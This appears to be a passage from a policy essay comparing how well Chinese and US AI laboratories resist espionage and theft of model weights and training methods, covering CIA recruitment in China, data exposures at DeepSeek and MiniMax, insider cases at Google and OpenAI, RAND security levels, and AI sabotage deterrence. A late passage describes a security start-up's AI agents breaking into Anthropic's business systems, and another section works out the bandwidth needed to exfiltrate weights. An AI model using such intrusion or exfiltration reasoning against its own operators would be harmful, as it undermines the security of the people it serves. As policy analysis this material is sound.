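Glenn Chafetz, a former CIA officer who was the agency's first chief of tradecraft and operational technology, warned that a service such as China's could also discover a meeting months later by searching old footage with AI. If a foreign officer meets Lin in a Hangzhou park in March and Chinese investigators learn in September that he is a spy, they can search the recordings for everyone he met. Travel limits make spying harder by keeping more of these meetings inside China, and briefings and interviews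 at work give Lin's colleagues more chances to notice something odd.

Severe penalties discourage recruiters as well as sources. Susan Miller, who ran five CIA stations, told the Post that she would rather have one good agent than 20 mediocre ones, partly because the mediocre ones could go to prison "for something inconsequential". An agency that shares her view will not approach a junior engineer for a few training settings, but it may still approach someone who can supply a whole training system.

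One former official told the Post that the CIA's recruitment of new agents had fallen by double-digit percentages since 2019. The figure is worldwide, and the pandemic accounts for part of the fall, so it only weakly supports the view that Chinese surveillance works.

Chinese officials may also not be watching the people a spy agency most wants to recruit. A former senior intelligence official told the Post that some of the best recruits work in communications departments, because they can help the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, get into computer systems. In a Chinese embassy, he said, the code clerk is a more valuable recruit than the ambassador. At Lin's laboratory, the most valuable recruit might be a systems administrator who has never written a paper. The officials' list for travel approval could easily omit such a person, so the employer's own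 vetting and limits on access matter more.

### The network the CIA lost

Between late 2010 and the end of 2012, China's security services broke up most of the CIA's network of informants in the country. Former officials told the New York Times that China killed at least a dozen of them, one in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building (*China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants*, reprinted in The Irish Times). Two former senior officials put the number killed or imprisoned at 18 to 20. The Washington Post later gave a figure of up to two dozen.

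DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017) reports that American investigators disagreed about how China had identified the CIA's sources. Some suspected a traitor inside the agency, others thought the Chinese had hacked the system it used to communicate with sources, and a third group blamed careless spy work. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) reports that the investigators concluded that several causes had combined. Court documents described large Chinese payments to a former CIA officer named Lee, who pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2019. His betrayal could not explain all the losses, and the communications system had also been compromised.

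This is the best-documented case of China catching foreign spies on a large scale, but it is weak evidence for the controls on AI laboratories. It happened before the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law, and if the investigators were right, American failures caused much of the damage. The CIA had also managed to recruit all these people. Some former officials told the Post that the agency had rashly recruited large numbers of Chinese officials in the early 2000s. Those Chinese officials probably worked under closer supervision than engineers at a private AI company do.

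### Appeals in Chinese

In July 2023 William Burns, then the CIA's director, said the agency had "made progress" in restoring its human intelligence in China. The Washington Times (2023) calls this the CIA's first public acknowledgement of its disastrous losses there.

The agency then began to recruit in public. In October 2024 it posted messages in Mandarin, Farsi and Korean explaining how to contact it securely, according to Time's *CIA Videos Seek to Recruit CCP Spies*. On 1 May 2025 it released two Mandarin videos addressed to Chinese officials, which had more than 5 million views on their first day, according to an Associated Press report in Stars and Stripes (2025). Another video, released in February 2026, targeted military officers.

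Almost all the evidence that the CIA's recruitment videos have worked comes from the CIA itself. An official told Cohen, in *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video*, that the videos had led to new sources inside China. According to CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*, the agency also said that more people with knowledge of China were volunteering through its website, but it declined to give figures. A month later, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that outsiders did not know whether the campaign had recruited any member of the Communist Party or the armed forces.

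By then the videos had passed 100 million views on YouTube. China blocks YouTube, so many of the viewers may have been outside the country, and Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025) reported that many Chinese people found the message unappealing. But the CIA does not need wide appeal, since a handful of well-placed volunteers would justify the cost of a few short films.

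Officials have also claimed a broader recovery. One told the Post in 2025 that human intelligence on China "has greatly improved", and Ellis said in September 2026 that the agency was taking on its largest class of operations officers in 20 years. The CIA has reasons to sound confident, since confidence attracts volunteers and may make Beijing suspicious of its own people. These claims also concern China as a whole, so they could be true even if the CIA had excellent sources in the army but none at DeepSeek.

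### Coercion as a motive for spying

The CIA bases its videos on the idea that a harsh system makes its own members want to betray it. One of the 2025 videos shows senior party officials suddenly disappearing. In the 2026 video, a mid-level officer watches honest colleagues lose their posts, worries about his daughter's future and contacts the CIA. According to Cohen, American officials see Xi's purges of the military leadership as an opportunity.

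Travel limits could make some employees at AI companies resentful enough to spy, and officials who tighten the rules after each security scare will increase that risk. But resentment is far more common than espionage. Most people who dislike their employer or government complain, work less hard or leave, and those with family in China have a great deal to lose by spying.

The two effects can be put into a simple sum:

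sources = staff with access × share willing to spy × chance that a willing person succeeds

A government cannot assume that stricter controls will always reduce leaks, because they may also make more people willing to leak. If 1,000 people at a laboratory had access to valuable information, 1% of them were willing to pass it on, and one in five of those could do so without being caught, the laboratory would have two undetected leakers. New controls that cut the chance of success to one in ten would reduce that to one, but if they also doubled the number of people willing to leak, there would be two again. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

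By this reasoning, controls that staff barely notice look better. If Lin's employer limits who can copy the weights and records every copy, a theft is less likely to succeed and Lin has little to resent. Taking her passport gives her a grievance without protecting the files she works with.

### Exposed data and reported thefts

China's Data Security Law requires organizations to protect data, but that does not guarantee the data is secure. The incidents below all happened while the law was in force, though it is still unclear what went wrong in some of them.

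| What got out | When | Reported size | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai police records | Offered for sale in mid-2022 | A billion people, according to the seller | Reportedly a management page left open without a password |
| Internal files of i-Soon, a hacking contractor | February 2024 | More than 500 documents | Unknown; possibly an insider |
| DeepSeek's logs | Found in January 2025 | More than a million lines | Database open to the internet without a password |
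| Files said to come from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin | Reported in April 2026 | More than 10 petabytes, according to the hacker | Unknown; theft unverified |
| Private links that users sent to MiniMax's models | July to November 2026 | Unclear | Disputed |

The DeepSeek case is the best documented. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found an exposed database within minutes of starting to examine DeepSeek's public systems. It held users' conversations, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services, and anyone who found it could have taken full control of it. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly secured the database.

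The exposed records were logs, not model weights. Wiz thought an attacker might also have been able to take passwords and company files, depending on how DeepSeek had configured the server. Its researchers did not test this, for ethical reasons, so the exposure may have been much worse than what they saw. No public evidence shows whether anyone else found the database first. It was a very basic mistake for a company that had just surprised the AI industry, and no rule on travel or export licences would have prevented it.

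The Shanghai records and the i-Soon files came from the security side of the Chinese state. Journalists phoned people named in a sample of the Shanghai police data and confirmed that some of the entries were real, but the authorities never confirmed the total. I-Soon, based in Shanghai, did hacking work for Chinese police and state security bodies. Its leaked files included staff complaints about low pay, one reason outsiders suspected that a disgruntled employee had leaked them. If so, the case supports the argument about resentment, although the grievance was about pay, not state control. The security bodies and their contractors had more reason than most to know the secrecy rules, yet they still lost large amounts of data.

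The alleged breach of the supercomputing centre in Tianjin would be the most serious if it proved true. Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* reports that the centre serves more than 6,000 clients, including science and defence agencies. The hacker was trying to sell the data, which allegedly included secret defence documents and missile designs. Experts who spoke to the hacker and looked at samples believed the data came from the centre. But Tom's Hardware's *10 petabytes of sensitive data stolen from China's National Supercomputing Center* calls the incident unverified, and a seller has reason to exaggerate.

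The 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take up about 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. Ten petabytes is about 3,000 times as much. If somebody really removed that much data from a state computing centre, moving a frontier model's weights would have been a small job by comparison. However, the centre is not known to have held a leading laboratory's unreleased model.

### The MiniMax links

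Researchers at the American cybersecurity company Dragos uncovered the MiniMax case through a test in which they sent AI providers nearly 2 million requests containing private web links and dummy login details. Since nobody else should have known these links, a visit to one suggested that somebody had seen the request or something taken from it. Links that had passed through MiniMax's cloud were visited repeatedly two to three days later, even when users had asked for their data not to be kept, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report.

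MiniMax replied that an automatic security system had opened the links to check them for threats. It said it had stopped the practice, deleted the links and found no evidence that full conversations had leaked. Security checks could explain many of the visits, though a delay of days would be strange. They do not explain why one secret link appeared weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace app, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. They also do not explain why, after the visits to links stopped on 22 October, somebody tried to download private code collections mentioned in requests to MiniMax. The company did not comment on either point.

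An employee might have shared the link, or an intruder might have been reading the traffic. Feishu is a ByteDance product, but it is a common office tool, so the link's appearance there does not implicate ByteDance. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) treats the affair as a suspected exposure, which is fair because it is still unknown who opened the links.

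Another concern arose the same month as the one about MiniMax. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had stolen users' requests from three companies that host AI models. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many such hosts, dropped all three and stopped offering 125 connections to customers who want none of their data kept.

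In all these cases the data belonged to customers, and reading requests sent to MiniMax would not teach a stranger how the company trains its models. The exposure matters here mainly because it lasted for months and an outside company's experiment revealed it. If an intruder was responsible, MiniMax either failed to notice or kept quiet. If MiniMax's own scanner was responsible for all of it, the company's systems were copying confidential links that they should not have kept.

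### Chinese accusations against the United States

Chinese agencies regularly accuse the United States of hacking Chinese institutions. In September 2022 they accused the NSA of stealing more than 140 gigabytes of data from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research in Xi'an. In December 2024 China's national cybersecurity response centre accused American intelligence of attacking a materials research institute and a large technology company to steal trade secrets. In October 2025 the MSS said the NSA had attacked the centre that keeps China's standard time, beginning by taking data from its employees' phones.

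The US government has not confirmed any of these accusations, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. China also has a political interest in making the accusations, since American officials often accuse Chinese hackers.

The general charge is still believable. In 2014, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The documents describe how the agency got into servers at Huawei's headquarters and obtained source code for its products. Huawei was then a large private company with experienced engineers and good reason to expect American intelligence to target it. The operation shows that American intelligence was willing and able to enter a leading Chinese technology company, but it took place before most of the current controls, so it does not show whether they would have stopped it.

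None of the three Chinese accusations involves an AI laboratory. But a laboratory that had been attacked might want to hide it from customers and investors, and the MSS might not disclose the attack while investigating.

### Who checks the laboratories

No independent organisation appears to have published a test of how well DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba guards its weights and methods against theft. The RAND study of AI methods describes what protection would require, but it did not involve inspecting Chinese companies. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, publishes reviews of Chinese safety work, but these review companies' policies and do not test whether an intruder could get in.

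Chinese officials may know much more than outsiders about how well the controls work, because companies with important data must now send regulators a yearly assessment of their security risks, and state security officers can inspect a laboratory's precautions. These reports and inspections are not public. They could help considerably against the most capable attackers, or they could be mostly paperwork. A laboratory can file its assessment on time and still leave a database open, and an inspector will not see a database that an engineer sets up after the visit.

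AI tools are also changing how hard it is to defend a laboratory. Ellis said that they can now do in hours or minutes cyberattack work that would recently have taken hundreds of hours by hand, and that they help defenders too. A laboratory with strong models of its own should be able to use them to search its systems for weaknesses, though somebody would still have to fix what they find. An assessment from even two years ago would therefore be a poor guide to how well a laboratory is protected today.

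### Why thefts stay secret

Successful thefts are likely to stay secret. The spy wants to protect the source, and the laboratory may not know that it has lost anything. If it finds out, it may have to tell the authorities, who are unlikely to publicise the loss. Incidents become public when a researcher reports an open database, or when someone advertises stolen files or posts them online. A careful intelligence service would avoid such exposure, so the known cases underrepresent thefts by these services. None of the known cases is a confirmed theft of unpublished frontier AI work.

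Indirect evidence also reveals little about how well the controls work. According to The Washington Times, DeepSeek's cheap, competitive model caught OpenAI by surprise in early 2025. That surprise is weak evidence that American spies had no good source inside DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published a report on the underlying model weeks earlier, so people could be surprised even though the information was public. The CIA may also have known about the model without telling anyone at OpenAI.

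The CIA's losses in China give some idea of how long it can take for espionage to become public. China had finished breaking up the agency's network of informants by the end of 2012. Newspapers reported the scale of the killings in 2017, and the agency did not publicly acknowledge the loss until 2023. If a foreign service copied an unreleased model from a Hangzhou laboratory this year and both governments were equally discreet, the first press account might appear in 2031, long after the model had become obsolete.

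## How Chinese and US laboratories compare

Unlike some researchers in China, an AI researcher in San Francisco can travel abroad without asking for permission and can leave for a competitor within days. American AI companies decide for themselves how to protect most of their research. The US government relies mainly on criminal law, which it can use only after someone has stolen something or tried to.

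### American rules

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences that matter to AI laboratories. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to 15, but prosecutors have to show that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. Both offences apply only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep the information secret. The information doesn't have to be classified, so an ordinary training method can qualify. Since March 2021, Article 219-1 of China's Criminal Law has similarly punished anyone who steals trade secrets for a foreign organisation or individual, or illegally provides them to one. A prosecutor could charge Lin under it without showing that her method was a state secret or intelligence.

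American export law treats some conversations inside the United States as exports. If an engineer explains a controlled technology to a Chinese colleague who is not a permanent resident, the company may need the same licence it would need to send the technology to China. The rule affects work on advanced chips, but most methods for training language models are not on the control list, and the rules do not cover published research.

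The United States also came close to controlling exports of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule. China's ministries used the same threshold in their draft 17 months later.

The US government has no general power to hold private researchers' passports or approve their trips. The State Department can revoke an individual citizen's passport on national security grounds. It revoked the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff abroad, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1981. People with security clearances must report foreign travel, but staff at commercial laboratories do not normally need one. As a Chinese citizen, Lin would probably worry more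 about whether her visa would let her back into the United States.

Chinese law requires every company to guard against spies, but American law puts no such general duty on commercial laboratories. The nearest American equivalent is a voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. The White House said on 3 December that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so it is too early to know how thoroughly the auditors will examine defences against theft.

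### How American laboratories work

American laboratories employ people from many countries, including many from China. The research centre MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. A foreign intelligence service may be able to put pressure on some of these people through relatives at home. But if American laboratories excluded researchers from China, they would lose a large part of their best staff, and nationality is a poor predictor of who will steal. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions, in 2022 after critics complained that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin.

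Staff also move easily between American companies. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce most non-compete agreements, whereas a Chinese employer can hold senior staff to one for up to two years. Departing engineers may not take files or disclose trade secrets, but they keep the know-how they gained on the job. A foreign intelligence service that wants a method known at several companies can therefore look for a source at whichever company is least careful.

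Laboratories limit the damage from leaks by giving each employee access to only some secrets. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could learn about new models, kept some technology on computers without an internet connection and installed fingerprint checks at certain doors.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its network, which helps protect model weights from theft because the files are so large. A model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes up about 3.2 terabytes, so a thief who could send out only one megabyte per second without setting off an alarm would need 37 days to copy it. The limit does little to protect training methods, because a 50-kilobyte description of one could be sent at that rate in a twentieth of a second.

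### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sorts defences by the strongest attacker they can probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied the same scale to methods.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days, with $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with $10,000 |
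| 3 | Criminal group, or an insider | Ten people for several months, with $1 million (an insider needs far less) |
| 4 | Leading state service on a standard operation | 100 people for a year, with $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, with $1 billion |

A state service can run more than 100 operations of the fourth kind a year, so a laboratory can face one without being a top priority.

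*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a policy essay from mid-2026, gives the most recent estimate of security at American laboratories. It puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3, with a few measures from level 4. In *Security*, an undated talk, the security researcher Lisa Thiergart put most of them between levels 2 and 3 and stressed that this was her own estimate. No outside inspector has published a rating, and the companies have reasons not to advertise their weaknesses. But both estimates imply that a competent state service could probably steal from an American laboratory.

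Level 5 is still mostly a plan. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the best current practice does not reach it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wants the US government to lead a national effort to reach that level. Anthropic's safety policy recommends level 4 for the industry, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

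Nobody has published a rating for a Chinese laboratory. Some of the reported Chinese controls resemble measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put near the top of the scale. They list strict policies on international travel and a duty to report personal relationships at level 4, and travel restrictions and staff with government clearance at level 5. But the levels are cumulative, so a laboratory whose engineers need permission to travel may still fail at level 1. In January 2025 DeepSeek left a database open, the kind of mistake that the RAND team's experts thought even an amateur could exploit.

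American laboratories seem to have the opposite weakness. They have spent heavily on securing their networks, but they restrict their employees' private lives much less. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that the strictest measures would slow research, but disagreed about whether the extra protection was worth it. If only one American company adopted these measures, it could lose engineers to its competitors.

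### The American record

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to trial evidence in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

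In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding is appealing against them, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

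The US government still treats the case as theft for Chinese companies. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's start-up and four entities connected with the Chinese investor MiraclePlus. It used a 2023 law that penalizes foreigners who take part in or profit from major thefts of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of these entities' shares or bonds.

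Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That helped him in court, but it is worrying for Google that he could still upload files for about a year. A trained agent would presumably have been harder to notice.

The second case began on 30 September 2026, when OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say an engineer on its product team, who had no permission to enter the room, had wrapped the device in toilet paper and plugged it into the television. OpenAI's leaders used the room to discuss unpublished research and meet government officials.

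Prosecutors say the engineer, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. They have not said what he meant to do with the recordings, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). His lawyers say his family was going to Saudi Arabia for his paternity leave and he always planned to return. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting conversations, 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports, and the allegations remain unproved. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

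In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' administration and sales software to reach salaries, job offers, internal messages and meeting transcripts, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. Anthropic said that they had not reached its weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. It had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and blocked the agents the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the intrusion meant for national security.

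Losing sales records is much less serious than losing a model, as Anthropic says, but some meeting transcripts could reveal a training method or a plan for the next model. It is not publicly known whether the transcripts that Cathedral reached contained such information.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several more security lapses. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, and unauthorised users used a contractor's access to reach its restricted Mythos Preview model. No one is known to have stolen a frontier model's weights in any of these American cases.

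### The comparison by route

In the table, "harder" means that outsiders would have more difficulty obtaining information by that route. The first row covers what companies give away, which determines how much is left to steal, although it is not itself a form of penetration.

| Route | Harder side | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | United States | Leading US companies keep their best weights closed; DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs with detailed reports | High |
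| Travel and contact | China | Reported travel approvals, and heavy surveillance of meetings inside the country | Moderate |
| Hiring | China | Travel approvals and non-compete agreements; California's rules favour movement | Moderate |
| Company sale | Roughly equal | Both governments review foreign purchases and have ordered companies to undo them | Moderate |
| Insiders | Probably China, against foreign spies | Risk of detection and heavy sentences; no count of recruits on either side | Low |
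| Networks | Unclear, perhaps the United States | DeepSeek's open database; estimates of level 3 for US companies | Low |

China's advantage in travel and contact depends more on where a meeting takes place than on the new rules for AI staff. A Chinese intelligence officer in San Francisco has to avoid the FBI, but he can invite an engineer to lunch without being recorded by a police network of a million cameras. He can also approach her through a recruiter, an investor or a university friend. An American officer in Hangzhou has fewer safe ways to meet an engineer, and the engineer has more to fear if she accepts.

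The evidence for this is mostly about the conditions for recruitment. If researchers could count the engineers each side had recruited, the result might be surprising, because an American intelligence service that expects difficulties in China may try harder to recruit Chinese staff abroad.

Hiring also favours China. Many researchers at American laboratories speak Chinese and have family in China, so they could realistically take a job in Beijing or Shanghai. In early 2025, ByteDance hired a senior Google researcher to lead part of its AI work. Such a move is lawful if the researcher takes no secrets, and no American official has to approve it. Chinese engineers move to the United States too, but a founder or leading researcher on the officials' list may now need permission even to attend an interview.

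The two countries' controls on company sales are more alike. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block a foreign purchase, and since 2018 it has been able to review some small investments that give a foreigner access to sensitive technical information. China went further in the Manus case by applying its controls to a company that had already moved abroad. But the largest American laboratories need less of this protection, since few foreign buyers could afford OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026.

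Insider threats are harder to compare because employees take secrets for different reasons. A foreign government may recruit them, or they may want to start a company, as Ding did. Chinese surveillance works mainly against foreign recruitment, since an engineer who copies her employer's code for a local competitor does not need to meet a foreign intelligence officer or leave the country. China might therefore be better protected than the United States against foreign recruitment but not against ordinary theft.

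The closest thing to a fair comparison of network security comes from tests by two outside teams. Wiz found DeepSeek's open database within minutes. Cathedral's agents needed up to 12 hours to get into Anthropic's business software, and Anthropic noticed some of their activity. The comparison favors Anthropic, especially since Cathedral had the AI tools of late 2026.

But each case is a single test, the two tests were 21 months apart, and DeepSeek was a small company that had just become famous. Wiz also did not test how much further it could have gone. The two cases favour the American side only slightly, and could mislead if DeepSeek has since improved its defences.

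### Why more thefts are known from American laboratories

It is tempting to count the known cases and conclude that American laboratories are easier to rob. There are several from the United States and no confirmed theft of unpublished frontier work from China. But the number of known thefts depends on more than the quality of a laboratory's defences:

known thefts = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a theft becomes public

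As an invented example, suppose that spies and dishonest employees make 100 attempts to steal from American laboratories, that 5% succeed, and that 40% of the successes become public. That makes five thefts, two of them publicly known. They make only 30 attempts on Chinese laboratories, but 20% succeed and 5% of the successes become public. That makes six thefts, most likely none of them publicly known, even though each attempt was four times as likely to succeed as one on an American laboratory.

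There are good reasons to think that the first and last terms differ. American laboratories have led the field for most of the period and, unlike DeepSeek, keep their best weights secret, so there is more to steal from them.

American prosecutors also publish indictments and try most cases in open court. The public knows how many pages Ding took because the government had to prove it to a jury. Chinese authorities are much more secretive about such cases, so a Chinese laboratory that lost a model might never have to disclose the loss.

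US companies do not disclose every incident, though. OpenAI told its staff, but not the public, about the 2023 intrusion into its messages, and the New York Times reported it more than a year later. Google and OpenAI could hardly have kept the two criminal cases secret, but a company that discovers a theft and only dismisses the thief may never appear in the record. The American total is therefore also too low, by an unknown amount.

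The difference between several known thefts from US laboratories and none from Chinese ones is poor evidence of which country protects its laboratories better. The argument that Chinese laboratories are harder to penetrate has to rest on the conditions a spy would face in China. Those conditions give China a clearer advantage in limiting human contact than in protecting computer networks.

A matched test would be far more informative. The same team would attack a similar copy of each side's systems with the same tools and time limit, so differences in the number of attempts and in publicity would no longer affect the comparison. The American audits might produce something comparable for six companies if they include attacks and the results are published. China's yearly security assessments are not public.

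### What unequal leakage would change

If American laboratories lose more of their methods than Chinese ones, the United States gains less from being ahead. A rival can catch up through its own research or by stealing, and it will use whichever is quicker:

effective lead = the smaller of (lead without theft) and (time to steal a method + time to put it to use)

Suppose an American laboratory would be nine months ahead of its Chinese rival without any theft. If the rival obtains each new method two months after its discovery and needs another three to use it, the actual lead is five months. If the American laboratory skipped some safety tests to extend its lead without theft to 12 months, it would take on more risk, but its actual lead would still be five months. Better security that delayed each theft by another two months would lengthen the actual lead to seven.

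This assumes that the rival can steal everything important and has the chips to use it. A Chinese company short of advanced chips might need a year to apply a stolen method to a large model, in which case the theft would hardly affect the lead. The assumption fits small improvements in training best, since they are easy to steal and test.

The same calculation applies to a Chinese laboratory that develops its own method. Travel approvals and surveillance may delay theft of the method, but if the company publishes it after three months, rivals can start using it then. DeepSeek therefore chooses to give up part of its lead when it publishes a method.

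When a laboratory keeps its work secret, outsiders have to guess how advanced it is. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that it had only a handful, but by then fear of a "missile gap" had helped to justify a large American build-up. If US officials overestimate a secretive Chinese laboratory in the same way, American companies may race to close a gap that does not exist, while officials who underestimate one may relax too soon.

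Misjudgement would be most dangerous if governments were ready to attack each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, for example by hacking its data centres. They think this prospect can deter such attempts, much as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack, and they call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It requires each side to know roughly when the other is getting close to succeeding, and they expect espionage to provide much of that information.

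In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that a government can see a missile launch but may not be able to tell how close a rival is to a decisive AI system, or whether sabotage would stop the work or only delay it. Their objection is stronger if one country's laboratories leak more information than the other's. A Chinese government with good sources in San Francisco would know which project to attack and when, while an American government without sources in Hangzhou might attack a harmless project because of a rumour, or miss a dangerous one.

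Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that deterrence does not need perfect information. Very large training runs require huge data centres, which satellites can photograph, and a government may not want to bet that its rival has noticed nothing. This is a fair reply for projects whose progress depends mainly on scale, but it works less well for new training methods, because adopting one does not change how a data centre looks from above.

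The United States could reduce the imbalance by bringing its own laboratories up to level 5, which would protect their lead but also make it harder for Beijing to judge American progress. Chinese open releases also reduce the imbalance a little by revealing Chinese progress. Anyone can test Kimi K3 to measure what Moonshot was able to build by July 2026, but not the model Moonshot is training now.
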